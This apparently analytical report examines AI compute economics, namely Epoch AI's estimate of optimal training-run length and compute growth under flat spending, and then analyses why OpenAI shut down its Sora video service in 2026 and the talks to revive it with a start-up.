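Epoch AI assumes that software makes training 3 times as efficient each year and that chips improve 1.35-fold a year. That gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best training run length of 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. Fast software progress is the main reason to keep runs short. If only chips improved, at the newer rate of 1.49-fold a year, the best length would be 2.5 years.

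The limit on run length is soft. Under the formula, a run of twice the optimal length still yields 74% of the maximum, and a run of half the optimal length yields 82%, so a developer with a good reason to train for a year loses little.

Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of *g* because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. Replacing the chips they already have is harder, so they can still benefit from waiting for better ones. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, although new chips arrive in generations.

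Training runs for leading text models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027 (90% range August 2025 to September 2029). Without another source of growth, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a 1,000-fold increase would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that would cost more.

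### If spending stops growing

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, so this growth is more easily interrupted than chip progress. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase would take at different rates of spending growth.

| Yearly growth in spending on a training run | Yearly growth in training compute | Years to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold, the current trend | 5-fold | 4.3 |
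| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| None | 1.49-fold | 17 |

If the current trend continued for 4.3 years, a training run would cost about 200 times as much. The successor to a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost more than $20 billion. Few companies could pay that without large new revenues, so the middle row may be a better guide to the early 2030s than the first.

The supply of computing for users would also grow more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate that gives a 1,000-fold increase in 7.5 years. If spending on chips stayed flat, the same increase would take 17 years.

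Flat budgets wouldn't by themselves change how many times more computing video needs than text, but they would make companies choose more carefully how to use their chips. They would first drop output that needs a lot of computing and brings in little revenue. OpenAI made such a cut in 2026, while its budget was still growing.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching speech and sound, and an app for sharing the clips on 30 September 2025. It announced the closure on 24 March 2026, less than six months later. The decision covered the app, the developer version and video inside ChatGPT (VideoWeek, 2026). At the same time, OpenAI gave up a partnership in which Disney would have licensed its characters and taken a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).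 The product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

Estimates of Sora's daily cost differ by a factor of 15. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $1 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Forbes estimated $15 million, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026), which also quotes an executive calling Sora "currently completely unsustainable".

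The lower figure fits better with what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 H100s running continuously, or 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The higher figure would pay for 310,000, or 18%. Over a year, it would come to $5.5 billion, most of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI seems to have spent on serving all its users in 2025. Sora may have cost the higher amount per day for a few busy weeks, but it is unlikely to have done so for longer.

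Even $1 million a day was a lot for the number of people using Sora. The Journal reported that the app reached about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. At 500,000 users, $1 million a day is $2 per user per day, or $60 a month. EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reports that Sora was first among free apps in Apple's App Store in October and later fell to 126th.

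OpenAI also had more profitable uses for the chips. Before the announcement, it reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the Sora team had proposed training another video model for use in ChatGPT, but the company decided against it because of the cost. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests."

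A video service can therefore cover its costs and still be shut down. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 and earns $3 from video or $10 from coding. Video makes a profit, but while chips are scarce, each hour spent on it gives up the extra $7 that coding would have earned. Cheaper chips don't change that $7 gap, because they raise the profit on both equally. Video moves up the ranking only if each chip-hour produces more clips, as with the recent software, or if customers pay more per clip.

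Heavy computing use can't be the whole reason OpenAI shut Sora down if Sora needed only about 1% of the company's chips. OpenAI could have spared that many for a product with a growing audience. Some accounts still attribute the closure to computing alone. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) says Sora used too much of it. Some employees were surprised that Sora got so many resources when demand seemed weak, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026).

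Sora's weak safeguards also exposed OpenAI to copyright lawsuits, VideoWeek notes, and The Decoder mentions worries inside the company that low-quality clips would damage its brand. Competitors had overtaken the model. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th in Artificial Analysis's comparison of video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to concentrate on products with clearer revenue.

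The most convincing explanation is that demand was weak and the chips had better uses. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* contrasts OpenAI's retreat from "side projects" that needed many servers with the continued efforts of xAI and Google, which have similar technology. xAI's Grok Imagine alone makes an estimated 3.8 billion videos a year. Generating video cost too much for a company that could sell the same computing to programmers, though the cost didn't rule out a large service.

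In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing a revival of Sora with a start-up founded by the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt Sora into tools for filmmakers and give OpenAI shares in return, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. A month earlier, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had described the start-up's plan to train its own video models. Starting with a finished model such as Sora could reduce that cost.

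The start-up has no coding business that also needs its chips, and a film studio can pay far more for a usable shot than a phone user pays for a joke video. When the talks became public, the two sides had not agreed on whether the start-up would get the model's parameters.
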